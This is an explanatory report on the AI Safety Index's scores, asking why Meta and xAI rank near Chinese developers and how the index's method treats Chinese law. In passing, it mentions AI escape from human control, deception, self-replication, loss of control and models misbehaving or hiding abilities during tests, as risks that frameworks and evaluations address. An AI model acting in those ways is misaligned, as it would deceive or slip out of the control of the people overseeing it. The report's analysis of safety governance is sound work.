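# Safety ratings that place Meta and xAI alongside Chinese AI developers

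## What are these ratings, and which explanations are they used to test?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it roughly every six months. A panel of outside experts reads evidence about each company and grades the company in six domains. The institute averages the grades into a score on the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A, 1.0 is a D and 0 is an F.

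In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored four companies within 0.15 points of each other: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 1.17; the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) at 1.12; Meta at 1.10; and DeepSeek, also Chinese, at 1.02. Anthropic, the American company that came first, scored 2.67. The institute described a "clear divide" between the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other five. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the top three, scored 0.91 points more than xAI, and the five companies below the divide were all within 0.19 points of each other.

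Journalists reported the same table in two ways. The Independent grouped the results by country, with US companies receiving the best marks and Chinese companies the lowest. This fits the top and bottom of the table, where Alibaba Cloud came last with 0.98, but omits that Z.ai finished ahead of Meta. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Tech Brew article that Fortune republished, grouped Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as recipients of some of the worst grades on existential safety, the index's domain for extreme risks from future AI.

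### The companies and the raters

The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Five are US-owned: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which makes Grok. SpaceX now owns xAI, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. Three companies are Chinese: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models. The ninth, Mistral, is French and first joined the index in this edition. The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

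The institute was founded in 2014 and had early support from Musk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It is the most prominent rater, but there are others. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores the safety policies that AI companies publish. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims, a site that examined their statements about dangerous capabilities. He last updated both in September 2025. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for part of another.

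### Frontier safety frameworks

Much of the grading is based on companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) follows SaferAI in dividing a framework into four parts. For biological weapons, for example, *risk identification* means working out how a company's model could help somebody make a pathogen, using published research, adversarial testing and models of likely attackers. In *risk analysis and evaluation*, the company sets a threshold that tests can detect, such as the model giving a novice substantial help, and ties a response to it. *Risk treatment* is that response, such as filtering the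 model's answers, tightening security around its parameters, delaying its release or monitoring it afterwards. *Risk governance* covers who makes the decision, who checks that person, and what the company tells the public.

At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write such frameworks. Each framework is still the company's own policy, and companies do change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models once their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to understand and control them, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026).

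By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found none at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. So the companies split by country on whether they have a proper framework, with Meta and xAI on the American side. Their low scores have to come from what their frameworks contain or from the other five domains.

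### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people and funders who try to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It began with charity for the global poor, which is still a large part of its work. In a November 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and with persuading farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages.

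Part of the movement has long worked on catastrophic risk from AI, using reasoning similar to its reasoning about malaria. A donor asks how many people a problem could harm, how likely the harm is, and how much one more dollar or researcher would change. If advanced AI has even a modest chance of killing most of humanity, and few people are working to prevent it, then slightly reducing that chance is worth more than almost anything else the donor could fund. Alexander believes there is a serious risk of human extinction from AI within a few decades. Critics reply that the estimates used in this reasoning are speculative. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, add that caution also causes deaths by leaving diseases uncured.

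The movement has no clear boundary. Alexander concedes that his list of achievements slightly conflates EA with rationalism, a neighbouring subculture devoted to clear thinking, and with "AI doomerism". Plenty of computer scientists fear an AI catastrophe without any connection to EA. This matters when explaining safety scores by *EA presence*, meaning the extent of a company's ties to the movement through founders, staff, investors, board members, advisers and research partners, because a company could have many people who worry about AI but little EA presence.

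### The geography explanation

According to the geography explanation, scores differ mainly because companies work in countries with different laws, politics and business cultures. This is a more serious idea than the crude claim that Americans care about safety and Chinese people do not.

One explanation is that the companies work under different laws. The Future of Life Institute describes American and European practice as emphasizing voluntary self-governance and public documentation. Chinese developers work under binding national laws, local regulations and technical standards, so they have less reason to publish their own policies. The institute told all three Chinese companies that their ratings largely reflect this regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership.

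Culture is a second possible explanation. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer researchers there had opinions about long-term social risks or a drive to influence them. They saw their job as building the best model. Lambert first attributed this to humility, then corrected the post to say that these researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. A reader who claimed to work at one of the companies replied that an engineering mindset, and power, often overwhelm broader thinking about society and morality. These accounts describe individual researchers, while the index mostly grades what companies disclose and commit to, but it is hard to imagine that researchers' attitudes have no effect on those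 disclosures and commitments.

National politics explains the ratings less well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcaster's account of a trip there, compares a speech by Xi Jinping about keeping AI under human control with the most safety-minded remarks of prominent American politicians, and judges Xi to be more hawkish on safety. If leaders' views directly shaped company practice, Chinese developers should be rated higher than they are.

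In its July 2026 summary, the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". It pointed to three failing grades, which, as Axios also noted, went to one company each from the US, China and Europe. Those grades show that companies in all three regions can fail, but they leave open whether companies in one region do better on average.

### The EA-presence explanation

The EA-presence explanation holds that companies score well on frontier safety mainly because people and money from effective altruism shaped them. In this account, people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous start or join a company. They set up research teams, test models for dangerous capabilities, invite outsiders to repeat the tests, and write the results into a framework. Raters look for these things. A company that never hired such people would have less to show them, wherever it is based.

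The comparison between Meta and Chinese developers is older than the index. In 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that hardly anybody in China worked on AI risk. A commenter replied that Chinese companies' attitude would at first be like Meta's. The commenter reasoned that Microsoft and Google had partners, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, who at least talked about the danger of an AI takeover. Meta had no official position on that danger, and the nearest thing to one was its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissing it as fantasy on Twitter. The commenter expected Chinese attitudes to change once Chinese systems approached the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

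That comment was about attitudes, came two years before the December 2025 scores, and did not mention effective altruism as a cause. But it attributed the difference between American companies to the people they worked with, which is half of the EA-presence explanation.

Other writers have also given parts of this explanation. Astral Codex Ten credits effective altruists with founding the field of AI safety, helping to found Anthropic, and getting OpenAI and other major companies to commit to dangerous-capability tests by ARC Evals, an outside group now called METR. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, came closer to the full explanation in a later exchange on X. He argued that if Anthropic had never existed and safety-minded people had stayed out of AI companies, the field would be a race between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with no serious alignment teams at any of them. Vox describes Anthropic's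 outlook as heavily informed by effective altruism and says that the major American developers' differing ideologies and interests led them to adopt distinct internal practices.

Nobody has explicitly stated the full EA-presence explanation in print. Alexander defends a movement against its critics, and Vox describes a dispute within one country, but neither uses safety scores to argue that EA matters more than geography. Readers infer that explanation by comparing the scores with these histories.

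A competing explanation involves neither EA nor China. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp that weak regulation lets companies put competition ahead of precaution, because even a well-meaning company has an incentive to release its product before a rival does. This may well explain why no company's overall grade is above a C+. It is a much weaker explanation for why Anthropic's score was more than double Meta's, since both face the same American law and many of the same rivals.

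### What each explanation predicts

In their simple forms, the two explanations make different predictions about most of the companies.

| | Geography explanation | EA-presence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and xAI | Near Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and clearly above the Chinese companies | Far below Anthropic if their EA ties are weak, and close to other companies with weak ties in any country |
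| Mistral | High if European regulation raises standards; in any case apart from the Chinese group | Low if its EA ties are weak, in spite of European regulation |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Close together, below every American company | Low, with any differences among them following differences in EA ties |
| Changes between editions | Companies in one country rise or fall together as its laws change | A company's score moves after people or money with EA ties arrive or leave |

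Low scores for Chinese companies don't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. According to *AI Safety in China*, a follow-up by the LessWrong contributor who prompted the comparison with Meta, the field's only presence in the country was a community of expatriate effective altruists. The contributor guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them foreigners and most of them in effective altruism (EA), and called EA a "toxic brand" there because Chinese people distrust professed altruism. One reader disputed this and blamed the language barrier for almost all of the inactivity. Whether the cause is distrust or language, working in China is itself a reason for a company to have few EA ties. Meta, xAI and Mistral are a better test because they work outside China and could have had such ties.

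OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder cases for the EA-presence explanation. The index groups them with Anthropic, but Vox, which sorts companies by worldview, places OpenAI and Google with Meta, nearer the accelerationist end. The explanation works only if both companies have distinctly stronger EA ties than Meta, and the evidence for those ties must be independent of their good safety scores, or the argument is circular.

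## How did the AI Safety Index score Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers?

In all four editions of the AI Safety Index, the average score of Meta and xAI was closer to the Chinese companies' average than to that of the top three companies. The order within the lower group varied, with Z.ai finishing above both Meta and xAI in December 2024, below both in July 2025, and between them in the two editions since.

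The scores and grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the institute's three later reports. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
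| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The letter grades can mislead because, in every edition, a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, with no rounding up. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. (The text of that report gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's website and Axios give a C.) A D- is worth 0.7, so Meta in 2024 and xAI in 2026 both failed with 0.65. The numbers are a better guide, but the institute changed some indicators and some reviewers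 between editions, so a shift of a few hundredths of a point means little.

### Z.ai's lead in December 2024

The first edition covered only one Chinese company, Z.ai, which ranked fourth of six, ahead of xAI and Meta. Z.ai received no special treatment. The Future of Life Institute had considered raising its score and xAI's by a third of a grade because they were smaller companies, but decided against it.

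Z.ai beat xAI mainly on risk assessment, the domain that covers testing for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai scored 1.55 there and xAI scored 0, because xAI had published no substantive pre-release tests of its model. Z.ai told the institute in a survey that it tested its model's ability to help with cyberattacks and to manipulate people, and that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training a model. Reviewers still found this less thorough than the work of the top three.

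Z.ai outscored Meta mostly on transparency and communication, where Z.ai scored 2.17 and Meta 0. Reviewers marked Meta down heavily because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed and disparaged concerns about extreme risks. Z.ai scored higher in this domain partly because it cooperated with the institute's survey. The institute deducted a grade step from companies that did not engage with the survey, and only Z.ai and xAI had answered the specific questions. Z.ai still led without this domain, averaging 0.92 over the other five, compared with 0.80 for Meta and 0.45 for xAI.

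No clear gap separated the top three from the other developers in that edition. OpenAI, in third place, scored only 0.21 points more than Z.ai, whose score was closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's.

### The two gaps

If Meta and xAI belong with the Chinese companies, their scores should show a large gap from the top three and a small gap from the Chinese companies. The next table averages the overall scores within each group. The gaps use unrounded means.

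| Edition | Top three | Meta and xAI | Chinese companies | Top three minus Meta and xAI | Meta and xAI minus Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 1.11 (Z.ai only) | 0.97 | −0.41 |
| July 2025 | 2.17 | 1.15 | 0.50 (Z.ai, DeepSeek) | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| December 2025 | 2.35 | 1.14 | 1.04 (all three) | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| July 2026 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.74 (all three) | 1.33 | 0.25 |

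In every edition, Meta and xAI have scored further from the top three companies than from the Chinese companies, and their gap to the top three has grown each time. Their gap to the Chinese companies has varied much more, and in December 2024, unlike in the other editions, the Chinese companies scored higher.

The July 2025 edition gives the least support for grouping Meta and xAI with the Chinese developers. Meta and xAI each got a D, while both Chinese companies failed. xAI scored 0.53 points below Google DeepMind and 0.61 points above Z.ai, so it was slightly closer to Google DeepMind. Safety frameworks and information sharing account for about two-thirds of the gap between the American pair and the Chinese pair. On safety frameworks, Meta and xAI scored 1.5 each, and the Chinese companies scored 0 because they had published none, though Z.ai had promised one at the Seoul summit. The Future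 of Life Institute warned in the same report that its emphasis on self-governance and information sharing may have lowered the Chinese scores.

Five months later the gap had almost vanished, almost entirely because the Chinese companies' scores had risen. Z.ai rose by 0.50 points and DeepSeek by 0.65, while Meta and xAI each moved by 0.06 or less. DeepSeek went from 0 to 1.74 on information sharing and from 0 to 1.00 on risk assessment. Some of this may reflect a change in the grading. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute briefed reviewers on Chinese AI regulation for the first time and added indicators on information sharing. Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, had also joined the panel. The near-tie is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since it appeared just as the institute was trying to be fairer to Chinese companies. But the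 institute kept the briefing and the Beijing reviewer for July 2026, and the Chinese scores fell again.

The Chinese mean also covers different companies in different editions. Z.ai is the only Chinese company in all four, so it is the best single comparison. In individual editions, Z.ai scored well above or well below xAI and Meta, but its four-edition average of 0.93 was close to xAI's 0.95 and Meta's 1.03. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the top three on this measure, averaged 1.85.

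In the latest edition, from July 2026, Meta scored 1.32 and xAI 0.65, so their mean of 0.99 represents neither company well. The 0.67-point difference between these two American companies is larger than the 0.25-point gap between their mean and the Chinese one. Below the top three, the order by nationality was American, Chinese, Chinese, American, Chinese and French.

### The domains behind the grouping

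The December 2025 report is the latest to give a numerical score for each domain; the July 2026 report gives only letters. These are the December 2025 group means:

| Domain | Top three | Meta and xAI | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Current harms | 2.10 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.55 | 1.56 | 0.66 |
| Existential safety | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
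| Governance and accountability | 2.39 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| Information sharing | 3.01 | 1.53 | 1.73 |

The gap between the top three and everyone else is widest in risk assessment. In December 2025 all three documented their tests in model cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models. They also ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Reviewers praised their work on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full abilities during a test so that the company doesn't mistake an unhelpful answer for a lack of skill. Meta and xAI gave much less detail in their model cards, and both scored 1.18.

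The Chinese developer Z.ai scored 1.50 for openness to outside scrutiny, higher than Meta or xAI but far below Google DeepMind's 2.68. Z.ai was the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, and it arranged outside tests before using a model widely inside the company.

Grades are most uniform in existential safety, where every company outside the top three has received an F in every edition, 18 Fs in all. The top three have received only one F in this category, when OpenAI scored 0.67 in July 2025. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute explained that OpenAI had become less focused on safety and had lost most of its safety researchers.

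No company has scored above a D+ on existential safety in any edition. In December 2025, the lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over Meta and xAI was smallest in this domain, at 0.76 points, compared with 1.77 in risk assessment. The July 2026 reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Future of Life Institute, the three companies scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers.

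The Fs therefore fit the explanation based on EA presence, but they would fit equally well if the top three had larger research budgets and spent some of the money on safety.

The grades for governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, divide the companies into the same groups but are less uniform. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for being public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to weigh a public mission as well as profit. Meta and Alibaba Cloud had similar records. Neither had a public whistleblowing policy, but each had a code of conduct or ethics that mentioned channels for reporting concerns. Meta scored 1.28 and Alibaba Cloud 1.34.

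### The domains in which the group comes apart

Scores for safety frameworks divide the lower group by country, so they support the geography explanation much better than the overall index does. In December 2025 Meta and xAI averaged 0.90 points more than the Chinese companies, which still had no frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on the harm a model could cause, but judged that Meta had set the trigger for protective measures too high. xAI had numerical thresholds, but it was unclear how crossing one would affect a decision to release a model. In July 2025 both companies matched Google DeepMind's score of 1.5 in this domain, and in July 2026 Meta's C- was one step below Google DeepMind's C.

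The Chinese companies were ahead on current harms, a domain that covers how safely existing models behave, along with matters such as privacy and labelling AI-generated content. In December 2025 DeepSeek scored 1.67, 0.10 points below OpenAI, while xAI came last of all eight companies with 0.57. Reviewers gave the Chinese companies credit for watermarking AI-generated content, which national standards require. xAI had done exceptionally badly on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that regulations and company policies prohibit.

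The July 2026 index showed the same pattern. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta received a D- and xAI an F. DeepSeek also received a D-, so the lower group again included both American and Chinese companies.

On information sharing, xAI scored 2.20 in December 2025, close to Google DeepMind's 2.28, while Meta scored 0.85, the lowest of any company. The three Chinese companies scored between 1.54 and 1.92. Musk speaks openly and regularly about extreme risks from AI, and xAI had released its system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives before a conversation. It released the prompt after two controversies over changes that it described as unauthorized. Meta's leaders had publicly dismissed existential risk, and the company had lobbied against the EU's AI Act and two state AI safety bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE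 Act.

In the earlier July 2025 edition, too, some companies outside the top three outscored companies in it. xAI scored 1.85 on governance, ahead of OpenAI's 1.7 and Google DeepMind's 1.0. Z.ai and DeepSeek, at 1.35 each, also beat Google DeepMind. That edition counted lobbying towards governance, and reviewers credited Musk for publicly supporting SB 1047 while marking down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI safety laws.

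The overall gap in December 2025 was small because larger differences in individual domains cancelled out. Meta and xAI scored higher than the Chinese companies on frameworks and existential safety, but lower on current harms and information sharing. Without the frameworks domain, the Chinese companies would have come out slightly ahead, averaging 1.11 against 1.05. Meta and xAI were about as far from the top as the Chinese companies were, but for partly different reasons. An explanation based on a single missing factor, such as EA presence or being based in the US, has to account for those differences too.

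### Meta's rise in July 2026

Meta's score rose from 1.10 in December to 1.32, and its rank rose from sixth to fourth. It would have placed fourth even with its December score, because every other company that had been below the top three lost points.

Still, Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, and that its bug bounties now covered catastrophic risks. Meta had also run more internal and external tests, although none checked whether its models manipulate people. Reviewers saw a change in Meta's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. Meta also completed the institute's survey for the first time, so its grades may have risen partly because reviewers had more information.

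The reviewers thought the framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks and criticized it for giving the board no power over releases. They also noted that Meta had backed away from its commitment to pause development. Meta's written whistleblowing policy seemed reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticizing it. Meta's grade on current harms fell from a D+ to a D- in an edition that counted safety incidents and military use for the first time. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding.

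The change of leaders supports the explanation based on effective altruism's presence only if the new leaders had stronger ties to the movement than the old ones. Otherwise, it shows that leadership can affect a company's score without effective altruism being involved.

### xAI's fall

xAI dropped from fourth to seventh and lost 0.52 points. Its grades fell in four domains and rose in none. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of continuing engagement with existential safety. Its risk assessment had what one reviewer called "gaping holes", including no data on whether its model could help with AI research and development. Its framework had some useful thresholds, but xAI had not said who would decide what to do if a model crossed one, and no outside body would check. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding.

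xAI kept its F for current harms, this time with reviewers citing reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a mass scale and to undress people in photographs. They also saw a gap between Musk's public statements and the conduct of his company, which was largely silent on policy apart from his personal support for SB 1047.

xAI did not answer the survey for this edition, although it had answered for all three earlier ones. In December 2025 it had used the survey to describe its internal whistleblowing policy, which it had not made public. Its governance grade then fell from a D to an F, and its information-sharing grade from a C to a D. The missing response probably explains part of both declines, but it cannot explain the sexual images or the weaknesses of the published framework.

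By July 2026, xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it had a published framework and they did not. Its fall also counts against a simple version of the geography explanation, in which American norms hold American companies to a shared minimum standard.

### The Chinese companies' losses

All three Chinese companies lost points as well. DeepSeek lost 0.55, the most of any company and slightly more than xAI. Z.ai lost 0.24 and Alibaba Cloud 0.11. Each fell from the D range to an F in risk assessment, because reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess.

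Alibaba Cloud's score fell the least because its grades in other areas rose. Reviewers found its performance on safety tests stronger than they had expected and credited it for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave. It still had no safety framework, but it got a D- in that category instead of an F, with credit for having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai got the same credit, but its governance grade fell to an F.

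The Chinese companies' scores have risen together once and fallen together once. The geography explanation predicts this, but changes in how the panel interpreted Chinese evidence could also have caused it. xAI's score fell almost as much as DeepSeek's in the latest edition, so the losses were not limited to Chinese companies.

### Mistral's last place

Mistral scored 0.33 in July 2026, the lowest overall score of any company in any edition. It failed five domains and got a D- for information sharing. The Future of Life Institute gave three main reasons: Mistral had no full safety framework, its models did badly on safety tests, and its leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI, sometimes dismissing them outright. Reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. It also had not answered the survey.

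The institute called this result "European dissonance", because the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. Mistral's low score suggests that strict rules at home are not enough to produce good scores. One company in one edition is weak evidence, and the rules may not have had their full effect, since some European deadlines had not yet passed when the reviewers graded it. But Mistral's score was only 0.14 points from DeepSeek's, and the complaint about its leaders was much the same as the one that had helped put Meta last in 2024.

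## What does the index measure, and how does it treat Chinese law and practice?

The AI Safety Index mostly measures what a company has told outsiders about its safety work. Experts grade evidence that, in many cases, exists only because the company chose to publish it or answer a questionnaire. Chinese companies publish less than American ones, partly because Chinese law requires them to report to the government instead. The method may therefore account for some of their low scores, and the grading documents allow a rough estimate of how much.

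### From evidence to grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, each covering a specific practice, such as running bug bounties. Ten indicators belong to information sharing, nine to current harms and six to risk assessment. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four each.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, including model cards, research papers, company policies, test results, news reports and leaders' public statements. They also emailed every company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely disclose. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing policies, and the rest cover outside testing before a release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud,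 DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered.

Staff then arranged the evidence on each company by indicator in grading sheets for seven reviewers. Six work at universities, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave one grade for a whole domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a D all agreed or disagreed widely.

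The six domains count equally, so an indicator usually counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%.

The scale also has a large step at the bottom. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. A reviewer who gives a nearly empty sheet a D- instead of an F therefore changes the average about twice as much as one who raises a C to a C+. This mainly affects the three Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral, which received 17 of the 18 Fs in the July 2026 edition. It may be one reason their scores vary so much between editions.

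### What a company has to do to score

The 37 indicators reward quite different things. The table sorts them by what a company has to do. The institute does not classify them this way, and a few could go in more than one row.

| What earns credit | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a document or answering questions | 12 | The four parts of a safety framework; a strategy for existential safety; the openness and quality of the whistleblowing policy; the system prompt; a specification of how the model should behave; a report to the G7; the institute's survey; incident reporting |
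| Running tests, research or internal controls | 9 | Dangerous-capability tests and elicitation; trials with human participants; independent review; outside testing; bug bounties; monitoring of models used internally; safety research; support for outside researchers |
| Having a model or product that behaves well | 7 | Four sets of safety benchmarks; protection against the removal of safeguards; watermarking; privacy |
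| Acting and speaking responsibly | 5 | Safety incidents; military use; treatment of whistleblowers; leaders' statements about extreme risks; lobbying |
| Signing a pledge | 3 | The Seoul commitments; the EU code of practice; a statement on superintelligence |
| Having a suitable legal structure | 1 | For example, being a public benefit corporation |

About a third of the indicators directly concern publication or disclosure. Most of the nine on tests, research and controls also depend on disclosure, because reviewers only know about a test if somebody has written it up. The main exceptions are the benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that outsiders can run without the company's help. These belong to the current harms domain, where Chinese companies have recently scored better than Meta and xAI. In July 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute had no benchmark results for Meta's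 newest model, Muse Spark, so it based Meta's D- in that domain on the rest of the company's record.

Some indicators do not separate the companies. The grading sheets report no independent review of any company's safety tests. Reviewers also found that nobody had run a human uplift trial on the models in question, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not, to see whether it makes a dangerous task easier.

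Releasing a model's weights can count both for and against a company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This counts against the companies on protection against fine-tuning, because anyone can train the models further until they stop refusing dangerous requests. It helps them on privacy, because users can run the models on their own machines without sending data to the company. In existential safety, the Future of Life Institute has treated released weights as support for outside researchers, although two reviewers for its December 2025 edition wondered whether such releases did more harm than good.

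The institute's own statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai, a Chinese company, did better on this indicator than all the American companies because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement and no leader of the other eight companies did. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed.

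### How silence lowers a grade

The Future of Life Institute admits that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its grading scale tends to count this uncertainty against companies that don't disclose. In risk assessment, the scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Reviewers who find nothing published can reasonably conclude that there is no credible assessment, but it's much harder to see how they could know that serious harm is uncontrolled.

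The entries on outside testing before release are an example. OpenAI's entry listed the British and American government institutes that test AI and several private testers, and described how much access they had. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, staff wrote that they had found no public mention of such testing. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had commissioned none for its GLM-5 model. All four companies got an F for the domain, so Z.ai's answer did not obviously help its grade.

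That answer also helps explain why Z.ai's grade fell, since its outside testing had earned it praise in December 2025. The sheet indicated that Z.ai had run internal safety evaluations on GLM-5 but gave no details of them, which hurt its grade further.

How a company presents a result can also matter. Anthropic's entry on cyber risk included CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find and reproduce software vulnerabilities. Z.ai had also published a CyberGym score, 43.2%, but according to a note in the sheet, it was unrelated to risk assessment. Presumably Z.ai had presented the score as a measure of its model's skill rather than its danger. Both companies used the same test, but there is some sense in treating their results differently, since a score alone does not show that a company has thought about misuse or decided what to do about it.

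Whistleblowing is harder to judge. xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies had no published whistleblowing policy, and all five scored 0 for provisions about AI safety, compared with 10 for Anthropic and 8 for Meta. Staff found no reports of retaliation against employees at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left "not much to evaluate", while others noted the clean record. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all failed the governance domain. Google DeepMind got a C- despite several reported disputes between Google and its employees, because it had described its policy in detail.

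Refusing the survey lowers a company's score in two ways, because answering it is itself an indicator and the missing answers leave gaps in other domains. Scores can also be too high. The institute can't verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so a company could get credit for a well-written policy that it does not follow. The institute also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. This limits the index as a test of the EA-presence explanation, since culture is one of the first things that safety-minded employees might change.

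### Chinese rules for AI services

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a Chinese company must complete two steps before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. The service must pass a government-supervised security assessment, and the company must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials may run their own tests during the process. Services offered only to other businesses are exempt, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report.

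Companies prepare for the assessment with a technical standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company complies with the binding rules. The draft that the institute described in July 2025 listed 29 security risks. It did not mention frontier risks, the catastrophic dangers that Western safety frameworks address, although a February 2024 draft had.

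After launch, companies must also label AI-generated content that could mislead people, and add hidden data to each file identifying the company and the content. They must limit the personal information they collect. If their service produces unlawful content, they must remove it, adjust the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. Penalties across these rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in serious cases, imprisonment.

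None of this covers catastrophic risk directly. The Future of Life Institute told its July 2026 reviewers that China had no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed frontier risks, and that the duty to report incidents was not aimed at catastrophic events. Some local and voluntary documents come closer to covering these risks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its regulation does not cover models from Z.ai in Beijing or from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as dangerous capabilities, but requires tests only for cyber risks. A national guidance document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, recommends regular testing for loss of control, and companies that ignore the framework face no penalty.

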